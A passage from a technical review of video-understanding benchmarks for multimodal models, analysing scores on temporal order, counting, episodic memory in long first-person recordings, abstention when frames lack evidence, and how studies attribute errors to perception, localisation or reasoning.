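|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | 50.0 | 94.5 | 68.9 | 56.2 | 42% | 14% |
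| Which of two objects' events came first? | 50.0 | 87.2 | 63.1 | 57.2 | 35% | 19% |
| In what part of the video did it happen? | 25.0 | 94.5 | 48.6 | 45.0 | 34% | 29% |
| In what order did three or four events happen? | 10.4 | 80.0 | 24.8 | 17.1 | 21% | 10% |
| How many times did it happen? | 25.0 | 84.0 | 18.3 | 18.7 | Below chance | Below chance |

Both models were better at judging statements about time than at counting events or putting them in order. This difference remains after correcting for chance, though it is smaller than in the raw scores because guessing earns 50% on the statements. GPT-5.5 covered 35% of the distance to human performance when comparing two events and 21% when ordering three or four.

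Missed events alone don't explain counting scores below chance, because a model that only failed to detect the events should score about as well as guessing. In one printed example, an apple came back into view four times and most models answered two. The filtering may have made such errors more common in the benchmark. If Qwen3-VL tends to answer "two" when it has no evidence, the filter would have removed many questions whose true answer was two. Other models with the same tendency would then score below chance on the remaining questions.

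The results do not clearly show that putting four events in order is harder than putting three in order, as it should be if errors accumulate with each event. GPT-5.5 got 19.2% of three-event questions and 30.2% of four-event questions exactly right, while guessing would get 16.7% and 4.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.2% and 13.2%. There were only about 50 questions of each length, which is too few to tell whether the longer questions are harder.

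Longer written reasoning did not help with order either. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason at length before answering scored 32.1% overall, compared with 25.2% for the standard version. On ordering, it scored 10.5% and the standard version 11.4%, both close to chance. Chen and colleagues argue that longer reasoning cannot recover evidence that the visual features do not preserve. The results fit this view, but the comparison is confounded because they also used the standard version to filter the questions.

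TOC-Bench has no plain object identification task, but it compares false objects with false events more fairly than EgoIllusion does. Some of its four-option questions refer to an object that is not in the video. Others refer to an object that is in the video but describe an event that never happened to it. In both cases the correct option rejects the premise, and people scored almost the same on the two kinds (89.4% and 89.5%).

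Of the 23 models, 14 did better at rejecting false events than absent objects, the reverse of the usual gap. GPT-5.5, for example, rejected 50.9% of false events but only 31.7% of absent objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on absent objects (50.0% against 46.0%), and Kimi-K2.6 did much better on them (60.6% against 47.4%). Most of the absent objects were altered versions of real ones, such as the same kind of object in a different colour, which makes them harder to reject than unrelated objects. Even so, the results show that models are not always more easily misled about events than about objects when the format stays the same.

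Some errors may come from frame sampling. Most models received 32 evenly spaced frames, or about 1.1 per second for a video of average length. Liu and colleagues tested two recent models at different frame rates on the very brief events in *Moment-Video*. Raising the rate from one frame per second to eight increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 26.9% to 36.3% and GPT-5.4's from 20.4% to 29.8%. Both remained far below the human score. Denser sampling might help less on TOC-Bench, where not all events are so brief.

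### Questions that combine several details

If errors accumulate, questions that depend on more details should be harder, even when none of them is about order. *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Zha and colleagues, February 2026) tests this with OmniVCHall, a benchmark of 9,027 questions on 823 videos, most of them two to ten seconds long. The benchmark covers eight types of detail: objects, scenes, events, actions, relations, attributes, time and camera movement. Some questions concern one type and others combine several.

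Xing and colleagues report average drops of 5.71% and 9.32% across 39 models on the combined questions, apparently for yes/no and multiple choice respectively. Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B fell from 75% to 69% on yes/no questions and from 61% to 53% on multiple choice. People scored between 91% and 96% in every format and at every level of complexity, so the combined questions were not much harder for them.

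The drop is modest for yes/no questions, perhaps because a model does not always need every detail to answer them. If a question asks whether a red car turns left while the camera zooms in, and the car is blue, the model can answer no from the colour alone. It needs to check every detail only when the correct answer is yes.

Combined questions are also longer. Some multiple-choice questions include options such as "None of the above", which lowered accuracy. In real-world videos, 33.8% of combined multiple-choice questions had such an option, compared with 27.8% of single-type ones. In AI-generated videos, the two shares were almost equal. Differences in options could explain a little of the drop, but not the drop on yes/no questions.

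The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 77% overall, while people scored 95%. The models did worst on camera movement, where they typically mistake a zoom for an object moving closer. This error involves change over time but not the order of events. GPT-4o's low score on speed and direction in Dr.V-Bench is similar. In both cases, models have trouble registering how something changes, a step that comes before comparing events.

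### Whether missed events could produce the gap

An earlier example had a model that registered 80% of events, compared them perfectly and guessed when it had missed one. The same calculation works for any probability *p* of registering an object or event. On yes/no questions about objects, it gives:

object accuracy = *p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p*

On questions about order, if the model registers the two events independently, it gives:

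order accuracy = *p*² + 0.5(1 − *p*²) = 0.5 + 0.5*p*²

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68.1% on objects in EgoIllusion, which gives *p* = 2 × 0.681 − 1 = 0.362 and a predicted score on order of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.362², or 56.6%. It actually scored 60.8% on order. Under these assumptions, missed events alone would produce a gap of 11.5 points between the object and order scores, which is more than the actual gap of 7.3 points.

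The table applies the same calculation to other scores on yes/no questions. GPT-4o has two values for EgoIllusion because its published scores conflict.

| Benchmark | Model | Objects (%) | Predicted order (%) | Actual order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoIllusion | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.1 | 56.6 | 60.8 |
| EgoIllusion | GPT-4o | 73.9 | 61.4 | 47.5 or 59.7 |
| Dr.V-Bench | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4 | 68.4 | 60.2 |
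| Dr.V-Bench | GPT-4o | 77.5 | 65.1 | 58.1 |
| Dr.V-Bench | Qwen2-VL | 72.8 | 60.4 | 53.3 |

On Dr.V-Bench, the models did seven or eight points worse than predicted. Errors in comparing events could explain the gap, but each actual score is based on only 60 questions and the differences are within sampling error. The models also answered the same 60 questions, so the three results in the same direction are not independent evidence.

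The calculation assumes that events are as easy to detect as objects, but they may be easier or harder. Brief actions are easy to miss, but so are the partly hidden objects in EgoIllusion.

It also assumes that yes-bias and priors do not affect the scores. Either could raise or lower scores on EgoIllusion's event-order questions, where the correct answers may not be evenly split between yes and no.

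The independence assumption is also doubtful, because some videos are clearer than others, so a model that registers one event is more likely to register the other. If it always registered both or neither, its score on order would equal its score on objects. With Gemini's value of *p*, the calculation can give any score on order from 50% to 68.1%, depending on how often the model registers both events. A correlation of about 0.37 between registering the two events would give 60.8%.

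The predicted score on order cannot be higher than the score on objects, however strong the correlation. But six of the 11 sets of scores in EgoIllusion were higher on order, so there must be a different explanation for them, such as easier events, helpful priors or an uneven balance of yes and no answers.

Even where the calculation fits the scores, it does not show that missed events caused the gap. If Gemini registered both events 36.2% of the time, as often as it registered a single object, but compared them correctly only 80% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, its score on order would be 0.362 × 0.8 + 0.638 × 0.5, or 60.9%. That is almost the same as its actual score, but the whole gap would come from bad comparisons.

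## Tests of memory for past events in long videos

To answer a question about a past episode, a model has to find the right moment in a long recording and identify what was there. If the question is where a cook put the peeler, the model has to find the few seconds in which she put it down and recognise the drawer or counter.

A model also has to notice when a question asks about something that never happened. One clear frame can show where a peeler went, but confirming that there was no peeler requires the whole video. A model that finds no peeler in 32 sampled frames cannot tell whether the video contains none or the peeler appeared between frames. It should reject the premise if there was no peeler, and say that it cannot tell if the peeler appeared between frames. EgoIllusion's episodic questions test whether models reject false premises, but mostly on videos of five minutes or less.

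### From locating a moment to answering in words

The task grew out of research on wearable cameras. In *Ego4D* (2021), Grauman and colleagues released thousands of hours of first-person video and about 74,000 memory queries. They took the term "episodic memory" from Endel Tulving, who used it for memory of particular experiences, as opposed to general knowledge such as the capital of France. Given a question such as "What did I put in the drawer?", a system had to mark the stretch of video that showed the answer, rather than reply in words. *Episodic Memory Question Answering* (2022) set a similar task, in which a system had to locate objects such as lost keys in a recorded tour of a home.

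In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Bärmann and Waibel (2022) turned Ego4D's text queries into questions with written answers. The videos averaged 8.3 minutes. The snippets annotators watched to find an answer averaged 19.5 seconds, including 10 seconds of padding, so the evidence took up about 2% of a video. In the stricter version of the task, a model had to compress the video into a fixed-size memory before receiving the question. The best such model matched the reference answer exactly 10.5% of the time, while a model given only the question did so 9.0% of the time.

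Exact matching can reject correct answers, such as "table" when the reference is "on the table". Later researchers added multiple-choice options, which reduce the effect of wording, according to *Exploring Multimodal LMMs for Online Episodic Memory Question Answering on the Edge* (2026). *EgoThinker* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores between 52.0% and 68.6% for eight small open models on the multiple-choice version. Neither version tests whether a model recognizes that something never happened, because Bärmann and Waibel let annotators skip unanswerable questions and dropped any question that three annotators had skipped.

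### Past and present states of the same objects

One way to isolate the effect of time is to ask a model about the same kind of thing in the present and in the past. *EOC-Bench* (Yuan, Dang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 3,277 questions on 656 first-person videos, which last from a few seconds to more than six minutes. A box in the last frame marks an object, and the model must describe the object's present state, recall its past or predict its future.

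People scored 90.7% on questions about the past, 98.0% on the present and 94.7% on the future. GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 54.9%, 67.3% and 69.1%, so it was better at predicting what would happen to an object than at reporting what had happened.

More than half of GPT-4o's 12.4-point gap between past and present tasks comes from one past task, which asks when something happened or how long it lasted. None of the present tasks is a counterpart to it. GPT-4o scored 34.5% on this task, and people scored 74.3%. On the other three past tasks, GPT-4o averaged 61.5%, which is 5.8 points below its score on the present tasks. The table shows these three tasks and the two present tasks that match them most closely.

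| Question about | Time | Guessing (%) | Human score (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object's state | Present | 26.3 | 99.3 | 71.5 | 62% |
| An object's state | Past | 29.4 | 97.0 | 66.0 | 54% |
| Relations between objects | Present | 23.3 | 98.2 | 52.9 | 39% |
| Relations between objects | Past | 26.5 | 94.7 | 46.6 | 29% |
| An object's location | Past | 26.6 | 93.5 | 71.9 | 68% |

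In both pairs, GPT-4o did worse on questions about the past than on those about the present, and its drop was larger than people's. But the kind of question mattered more than whether it was about the past or the present. GPT-4o was better at recalling where an object had been than at describing how two objects currently related to each other. The pairs are also not perfectly matched, because a question about the past requires the model to recognise the boxed object in earlier frames, where it has no box, and the past questions about relations often concern how they changed.

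Question format accounts for much of the gap in other models too. Yuan and colleagues published scores by format for 21 models, which on average scored 17.6 points lower on questions about the past than on questions about the present. On questions with a single correct option, the average gap was 4.6 points. This understates the difference, because guessing would score 29.5% on the past questions and 24.7% on the present ones. The models covered 34% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on the past questions and 44% on the present ones, so the past is harder for them, but by less than the overall scores suggest.

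Some questions about the past can be answered without memory. Given only the last frame, GPT-4o scored 36.8% on past questions, about 12 points above guessing. The last frame may show the result of an earlier action, or the model may rely on prior expectations. Giving it 32 frames instead of one raised its score by 18.1 points on past questions and 7.1 points on present ones.

Yuan and colleagues also sorted a sample of GPT-4o's wrong answers and attributed 93% of the errors on questions about the past to memory. Of these memory errors, they attributed 73% to poor use of earlier frames, 17% to interference from the current frame and 10% to missing frames. The "poor use" category does not distinguish failing to find a moment from misreading it.

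### Recordings that last a week

A few minutes of video is a weak test of memory. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EGOMEMREASON*, used recordings in which six people wore cameras for a week. On average, each of their 500 questions needs evidence from 5.1 separate segments and a search through 25.9 hours of video. Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of memory, with two tasks for each:

- Entity memory: tracking how an object's place or condition changed, and counting the distinct items of one kind.
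- Event memory: putting events from different days in order, and linking a description to the event that fits it.
- Behaviour memory: inferring where someone usually does something, and what they usually do next.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.6% overall, the highest of 17 systems, while guessing would score 16.8%. The means in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Guessing (%) | Mean of 17 systems (%) | Mean lead over guessing (points) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
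|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 19.6 | 31.7 | 12.1 | 46.0 |
| Counting | 16.7 | 32.9 | 16.2 | 28.0 |
| Ordering | 11.1 | 26.4 | 15.3 | 36.0 |
| Linking | 17.3 | 24.5 | 7.2 | 44.0 |
| Usual places | 19.3 | 35.8 | 16.5 | 44.0 |
| Usual activities | 19.2 | 34.5 | 15.3 | 44.0 |

The systems score low on ordering, but guessing also scores lowest there, and they beat guessing by about as much as on most other tasks. On average, the systems are weakest at linking, which requires picking out one event among many similar ones. This suggests that finding events is at least as hard as ordering them. Gemini 3 Flash, however, does worst on counting. Each task has only 50 or 100 questions, so differences of a few points for a single model mean little.

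Wang and colleagues report no human score. Their annotators could view the relevant clips and spent about 20 minutes on each question, so the annotators' work does not show how well people would remember a week's events.

In the most informative experiment, Gemini 3 Flash received only the clips that contained the evidence. Its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 67.2%, which cut its errors by 46% but still left almost a third of the questions wrong. Some of the improvement may come from hints. The clips contain little besides the relevant events, so they narrow down the possible answers to counting questions. If they were shown in chronological order, they would also give away the answers to ordering questions.

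Longer written reasoning made things worse. When Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its accuracy fell by roughly a third.

### Missing evidence and the reward for guessing

Ordinary accuracy scoring rewards guessing when a model has no evidence. Suppose a benchmark has 100 four-option questions, and 40 of them concern moments that the frame sampling skipped. Two models each get 42 of the other 60 right. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 42%. The other guesses, gets about ten more right and scores 52%, but also gives about 30 more wrong answers. If the benchmark counts both abstentions and wrong answers as hallucinations, the model that guessed appears to hallucinate less.

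In *VirtueBench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the scoring so that when the frames sampled from a video don't contain the answer, a model gets credit only for declining to answer. They took questions from existing long-video benchmarks, removed the answer options and sampled each video at up to five levels, from 64 to 1,024 frames. Annotators checked whether each set of frames contained the answer. The prompt included an instruction not to guess.

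The table shows results for six of the 25 models at 64 frames.

| Model | Correct when the frames held the answer (%) | Declined when they did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 61.7 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 40.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.1 | 80.2 |

The published scores imply that about 38% of the questions at this level were unanswerable. GPT-5-chat, the version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, therefore answered about 31 of every 100 questions without evidence, compared with 11 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored higher overall, 55.4% to 45.6%, but without credit for declining to answer, GPT-5-chat would lead by about 38% to 28%, even before counting lucky guesses.

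One question is how many grandsons the founder of Gucci had. In 64 frames from the video, the family tree is too fragmentary to show this. GPT-5-chat still gave the correct answer, four, probably from general knowledge. On an ordinary benchmark, this would count as successful recall.

Declining to answer does not always show good judgement, since a model that never answered would get every unanswerable question right and every other question wrong. Qwen3-VL-32B declined to answer the Gucci question even at 1,024 frames, when the full family tree was visible. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's low score on answerable questions may also partly reflect excessive caution.

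Yu and colleagues also found that removing the instruction not to guess cut the rate of correct refusals by nearly half for most models that had been able to refuse. A benchmark without this instruction may therefore record a hallucination where the same model, given the instruction, would have declined to answer.

### Not sampled, not found or misreported

The same wrong answer about a past event can have three causes: the sampling skipped the moment, the model received the moment but failed to find it, or the model found it but misreported what was there.

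VirtueBench gives the best measure of moments that frame sampling skips, because people inspected the frames. The share of unanswerable questions fell from about 38% at 64 frames to 22% at 256 and 15% at 1,024. GPT-5 failed on about 24% of all questions at 64 frames even though the frames held the answer, and on about 26% at 256 frames. Denser sampling therefore appears to have reduced only the failures caused by missing evidence, although the two levels cover slightly different sets of videos because some videos are too short for 256 frames.

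In the week-long recordings, it is hard to tell whether a model fails because the sampled frames miss the evidence or because it doesn't find evidence that they contain. Over 25.9 hours, 1,024 evenly spaced frames are 91 seconds apart, so many short events would fall between them. Supplying the right clips fixes both problems at once, so it doesn't show which one caused the failure. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose only from 33.4% with 64 frames to 39.6% with 512, then fell to 37.8% with 1,024. Skipped moments could still be a major cause, because even 1,024 frames are sparse over a recording this long.

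Liang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CapMem*, came closer to isolating the search for evidence. They wrote 1,000 four-option questions about first-person videos of up to an hour. They then compared a model's accuracy when it answered directly from frames with its accuracy when it first captioned short stretches of video and answered from the captions alone. Captions lose visual detail, so they should lower accuracy unless the model has trouble finding or using evidence among hundreds of frames.

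GPT-5.2 scored 37.3% when answering from video frames and 52.0% when answering from captions. But the captions covered every second of video, while the frame method used at most 768 frames, so the captions may have included more evidence. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on six Qwen models, using the same frames for both methods. For videos longer than 20 minutes, captions of 30-second stretches raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 6.1). For shorter videos, captions tended to lower accuracy.

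The gain of 3.2 points is a net effect, so trouble finding evidence among the frames could lower accuracy by more than that, with the loss of detail in the captions offsetting part of the benefit. Several models were also less accurate when the evidence came from the middle of a video than when it came near the beginning or end. This is a known weakness of language models with long inputs, and it suggests that the models sometimes fail to find evidence they have received.

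Models can still misreport past events after finding the relevant evidence. Wang and colleagues examined 100 failures by SiLVR, a system that searches written captions for relevant passages. They attributed 35% to not finding the right passages, 30% to perception, 32% to reasoning and 3% to a final answer that did not match the reasoning. For Gemini 3 Flash, they attributed 32% of failures to missing visual information, 28% to wrong visual details, 32% to reasoning and 8% to a mismatched answer.

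Giving Gemini the clips fixed more of its errors than the 32% attributed to missing information. The clips may also have helped it read details correctly, since they showed the relevant moments without hours of unrelated video. If so, how well a model perceives a moment depends partly on what else it has to process, and failing to find evidence is not fully separate from misreporting it.

### Length, difficulty and the number of clues

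A low score on a long video does not show that length caused the errors. Questions about longer periods often need more pieces of evidence, so a model is more likely to miss at least one, even if it remembers each moment equally well.

On EgoMemReason, Gemini 3 Flash scored 48.1% when the evidence lay within eight hours and 32.7% when it spanned more than 32 hours. The longer span may not explain the whole drop, since questions about habits occur only at longer spans. The pattern also differs by kind of memory. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on events fell from 31.1% at 8–16 hours to 13.5% beyond 32 hours, which is close to guessing, while its accuracy on objects stayed around 30%. The published figures for the shortest span are inconsistent, giving 40.3% overall but 28.5% for entity memory, even though all the questions at that span test entity memory.

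CapMem's short and long videos also differ in their activities and questions. VirtueBench keeps the question and video the same but varies how many frames it samples. To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to keep the question, evidence and frame rate the same and add different amounts of unrelated video. They would also need human scores at each length, because people forget too.

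## Sorting wrong answers by cause

Some researchers read a model's wrong answers and assign each one a cause. This method produced the breakdown of Gemini 3 Flash's failures on week-long recordings and the finding that perception failures caused 48.6% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on EgoIllusion. The figures vary widely between studies, partly because models differ and partly because researchers define and count the causes differently.

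### Traces, error types and judges

The judge, who may be a person or another language model, usually compares a reasoning trace, the steps the model gives for its answer, with a list of error types. In the more careful studies, the judge also has a reference trace written by someone who watched the video, which lists the correct steps and the times when the evidence appears.

Nagrani, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *MINERVA*, collected reference traces for 1,515 five-option questions about 223 videos, which last 12 minutes on average. They judged models' traces on four criteria:

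- Perceptual correctness: whether the model correctly identified objects, actions, speech and text.
- Temporal grounding: whether it gave a time range for each piece of evidence, and whether the range was right.
- Logical reasoning: whether its conclusions followed from what it reported perceiving, even if it had misperceived the video.
- Completeness: whether it left out any steps.

People scored 400 traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL on these criteria. Gemini 2.0 Pro also scored them, once with the reference traces and once without. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 1, and the correlation between Gemini 2.0 Pro's scores and people's.

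| Criterion | People's score | Model judge with reference | Correlation | Model judge without reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal grounding | 0.440 | 0.434 | 0.79 | 0.711 | 0.56 |
| Perceptual correctness | 0.625 | 0.484 | 0.59 | 0.684 | 0.45 |
| Completeness | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.24 | 0.871 | 0.07 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.770 | 0.848 | 0.17 | 0.920 | 0.21 |

Nagrani and colleagues concluded that the models failed mostly at finding and perceiving evidence in the video, and less at logic. The low temporal score calls for some caution, because a trace loses points for leaving out times as well as for getting them wrong. The judge's instructions include an example of a correct answer with no times, which gets full marks for perception and none for temporal grounding. The prompt that worked best on the benchmark did ask for time ranges, but a model that omits them has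 not necessarily used the wrong part of the video.

The 400 traces also include correct answers, since the researchers sampled questions at random and the three models answer between 35% and 53% of the benchmark correctly. The scores therefore describe the overall quality of the models' traces rather than the causes of their errors specifically. For one question, a model had to count the cars that pass while a man in a sweater vest first speaks. It placed the start of his speech at 7:15 instead of 0:05, but still gave the correct count of 11.

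A year later, *Minerva-Ego* (Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues, 2026) applied the same criteria to 1,160 questions about first-person kitchen videos. This time the models scored lowest on perceptual correctness, and they again scored well on logic and completeness. Their traces mentioned only 20% to 50% of the relevant objects in the reference traces.

The two studies differ on whether timing or perception is weakest, but neither found that logic is. *Minerva-Ego* used a model judge to score the traces, and its logic scores may be unreliable, because a model judge's logic scores in *MINERVA* barely correlated with people's. People also gave logic the highest score in *MINERVA*, but the criterion doesn't penalise a model for reasoning from false premises. A model that misses the hard part of a question may also score well on logic because it has only easy reasoning left to do.

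### Whether looking at the wrong moment is a perception error

One question in *Minerva-Ego* asks which item the camera wearer touched first with their left hand after rinsing the eggs. The model missed one of the two eggs, looked at a point in the video about 30 seconds too late and named a pan handle instead of an egg carton. A judge could record the cause as a missed egg, a wrong time or both.

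Questions about order can be even harder to classify. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to put three events in order: drinking water, putting a second knife in the dishwasher and pouring hot water into a flask. It placed the drinking last, when it came first, and reported that it had not seen it, so this mistake is a missed event. It also reported seeing a knife go into the dishwasher after the flask was full, but its answer put the second knife before the flask. This mistake could be one of perception, if the model miscounted the knives, or of reasoning, if it registered the events correctly and ordered them badly.

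How errors are classified can determine whether most of them are attributed to perception or reasoning. In *MINERVA*, the scores people gave to 400 traces fell short of full marks by 0.560 on temporal grounding, 0.375 on perception, 0.275 on completeness and 0.230 on logic, for a total of 1.440. If temporal grounding counts as perception, perception accounts for 0.935 of the shortfall, or 65%. If it counts as reasoning, reasoning and completeness together account for 1.065, or 74%. The criteria are not strictly comparable, so these percentages only illustrate how the same traces can support either conclusion.

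Researchers differ on how to separate perception errors from reasoning errors. Seth and colleagues count confusing "before" with "after" as a logical error. *Lost in Perception* defines perception as identifying what a diagram shows, including the principles it depicts, and reasoning as combining those elements to derive an answer. By that definition, noticing when the eggs went under the tap is perception, and working out which touch came next is closer to reasoning. The study also counts a wrong scientific explanation of a diagram as a perception error, though many researchers would call it a reasoning error.

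### Perception and localisation in RVG-Bench

*RVG-Bench* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when an event happened from an indirect description of it. For example, a model might have to find the action that made a burglar fall, which was a boy pouring water on the stairs. The benchmark has 1,890 such queries about 1,255 videos averaging 108 seconds.

The score is the overlap between the model's time range and the correct one, divided by the total time the two ranges cover. The best of 22 models, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, averaged 49.6%. People averaged 65.3% on a sample of 200 queries.

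To diagnose errors, Feng and colleagues counted an overlap of at least 50% as a success and sorted errors into four stages:

- Understanding: the model misread the query.
- Perception: it missed or misidentified something in the picture or sound.
- Reasoning: it had the evidence but connected it wrongly.
- Localisation: it identified the right event but gave inaccurate start or end times.

Localisation here is a narrower category than temporal grounding in *MINERVA*. When a model looks at the wrong event, its time range is wrong, but the error is classed as one of understanding, perception or reasoning rather than localisation.

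Gemini 3 Pro judged the failed answers from four open models, and the researchers reported the earliest stage that had gone wrong. Perception was that stage in 44.9% of failures by ChronusOmni, 45.9% by Qwen3-Omni, 53.0% by Qwen2.5-Omni and 79.9% by Video-R1-7B. Video-R1 receives no sound, although more than half of the queries need it, so some of its perception errors may concern sounds it never received.

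Four newer commercial models seem to show a different pattern. The table gives the share of their answers that received each label from GPT-5.5.

| Model | Localisation (%) | Reasoning (%) | Perception (%) | Understanding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0-Pro | 29.0 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 5.9 |
| Seed2.0-Lite | 38.6 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 33.2 | 24.9 | 20.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 34.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 3.2 |

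For Seed2.0-Pro, localisation and reasoning errors were about equally common, and perception errors were about half as common as either. Much of the difference could come from the change in method rather than from better models having overcome most of their perception problems. The judge was different, the percentages are of all answers rather than only failures, and one answer could receive several labels.

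Feng and colleagues also had both judges label the answers of Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B in the same way. Both judges ranked localisation errors as the most common, followed by errors of perception, reasoning and understanding. However, the results pool three tests, and in one of them the model already had a correct description of the event, so it had little to do except find the times, which favours localisation errors.

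### Counting the first error or all of them

Labelling each wrong answer only by its earliest failure overstates perception's share of the errors, because perception comes before reasoning. Suppose a model misperceives the evidence on 40% of questions and reasons badly on 40%, independently, and either mistake makes the answer wrong. Out of 100 questions, it gets 64 wrong: 24 from perception alone, 24 from reasoning alone and 16 from both. A judge who records the earliest failure attributes 40 of the 64 errors, or 62.5%, to perception, although the two stages fail equally often. Perfect perception would fix only 24 of those 40, because the other 16 also involve bad reasoning.

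Recording every error has the opposite problem, because one early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. In one question from *PerceptionComp*, a benchmark of questions that require several linked observations, the model has to find the colour of a shop sign, find a man who later carries a plastic bag of that colour, and name the shirt colour of the person closest to him. Gemini 3 Pro saw that the sign was yellow but followed a blue bag, picked a passer-by near it, and answered "white" instead of "black". A judge who counts every error would find at least three, though the last two might not have happened if the model had followed the right bag.

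Even the first error, following the blue bag, is hard to classify. The model saw the yellow sign correctly but failed to carry its colour over to the bag. *PerceptionComp* describes this as a failure of binding across time, although it looks like a misidentification. The rest of the chain is coherent once the model has made this error.

Gemini 3 models most often made their first error at the third step of a chain, and rarely at the first. If every step carried the same risk, first errors would be most common at the first step, because every chain includes it. With a 20% risk per step, for example, 20% of chains would first fail at step one, 16% at step two and 12.8% at step three. Later steps must therefore have been riskier, either because they were harder in themselves or because they depended on earlier results. Expert reviewers attributed 60% of mid-chain failures to spatial mistakes,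 such as choosing an object that fitted the description but was in the wrong place.

One way to avoid both kinds of miscounting is to correct each error and let the model continue. Singh, Nagrani and colleagues (2026) did this in *MINERVA-CULTURAL*, using questions about festivals, food, sports and other cultural subjects from 18 regions. They broke each reference trace into pieces of evidence and marked which pieces depended on others. Each time the model made an error, they labelled the error, gave the model a corrective hint and tested it again, until it solved the problem. This keeps an early mistake from causing errors in later steps, and reasoning errors that come after a perception error are still counted.

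They attributed 75% of failures to the visual perception of cultural elements. This is partly because every question in the benchmark had to require some visual cultural understanding. Recognising a ritual or a local dish also takes knowledge as well as perception, since a model can register its appearance correctly and not know what it is.

### Correcting one stage at a time

Tests that correct one stage, such as by giving the model the right evidence, don't depend on a judge to decide which stage failed. If the model then does much better, lack of that evidence was part of the problem.

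In *RVG-Bench*, Feng and colleagues gave models a correct description of the event but not its time. A model looking for the cause of the burglar's fall would be told that the boy poured water, and would only have to find when. The average score of 15 models rose from 26.9% to 36.8%. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 44.4% to 63.9%, close to what people scored without a description, while Video-R1 rose only from 6.4% to 8.3%.

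Gemini 3 Pro could therefore find most events when given a description of them. Both judges had ranked localisation as its most common error, but its large gain suggests it had trouble identifying which event the query meant. Misperception or bad reasoning could cause that trouble, and the description helps with both because it adds visual details. When models had to write their own descriptions before looking for the event, the average score was 27.0%, almost the same as without this step. Video-R1 still failed when given the description, which fits the judge's finding that it mostly failed at perception.

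*Minerva-Ego* tested hints about when and where to look. With 256 frames per video, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.5% of questions correctly. Choosing frames in which the relevant objects appeared raised this to 47.4%, and circling and naming the objects in the frames raised it to 47.3%. Doing both raised it to 50.3%. People scored 91.8%, so the two hints together closed about an eighth of the gap between the model and people.

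Looking at the wrong frames or objects is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem on these videos. However, the hints were imperfect. They covered 82% of the objects in the reference traces, and a frame that shows the right object does not always show the right action. Some of the gain may also have come from the written object names, which could reveal an answer. Raising the number of frames from 256 to 1,024 without hints brought the score to 49.8%.

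The largest test of this kind used video agents, which answer a question in three stages. They choose a part of the video, extract evidence from it, and then reason about that evidence. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) replaced the output of one stage at a time and kept the questions the same. The test used 2,522 questions about 227 videos. The median video lasted 26 minutes, and the median stretch of relevant evidence lasted 10 seconds.

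The table shows how often two agents, EVA and VideoMind, gave the right answer, compared with Video-R1. Video-R1 is a single model with no separate stage for choosing a part of the video.

| Part of the video supplied | EVA (%) | VideoMind (%) | Video-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part with the evidence | 46.6 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| The part the agent chose | 34.1 | 35.9 | Not applicable |
| The whole video | 27.0 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
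| A random part of the same length | 29.0 | 31.4 | 30.6 |

Showing a model the right part of the video instead of a random part raised accuracy by 17 to 18 points. Removing or replacing half the frames within the right part changed accuracy by at most about five points. Frames from elsewhere in the video did more harm than missing frames, which suggests that frames from the wrong moment mislead a model as well as depriving it of evidence. Gong and colleagues concluded that looking at the wrong part of the video is the main source of error.

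EVA got 65.9% of questions wrong when it chose its own part of the video. Giving it the right part reduced its error rate by 12.5 percentage points, or about a fifth of its errors. The reduction for VideoMind was similar. Most errors remained even when the agents were given the right ten seconds or so of video.

The comparison between stages is also uneven. The researchers tested the choice of moment by comparing the right part of the video with the wrong one, but they tested perception only by making the evidence worse, so their results don't show how much perfect perception would help. Losing half the frames from the same ten seconds may also remove little information, because those frames are often nearly identical.

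*Lost in Perception* comes closer to testing perfect perception in its still-image experiment, which replaced diagrams with correct written descriptions. With the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had previously got wrong, while LLaMA-4 Maverick solved only 7% of its own. This suggests that the main obstacle was perception for Gemini and reasoning for LLaMA, a difference that an average over models would hide.

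The experiment with agents also shows that some localisation errors may not matter much for answering questions. Gong and colleagues widened the correct video segment up to eightfold with almost no loss of accuracy. In *RVG-Bench*, a model that marks 25 seconds around a 10-second event fails because the overlap is only 40%, even though the marked range contains the whole event.

### Errors that judges miss

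Sorting errors also depends on whether the judge detects them. In *MINERVA*, the model judge gave traces an average of 0.711 for temporal grounding when it had no reference, while people gave them 0.440. With the reference, its average nearly matched people's. A judge without a reference may therefore miss many timing errors and undercount them.

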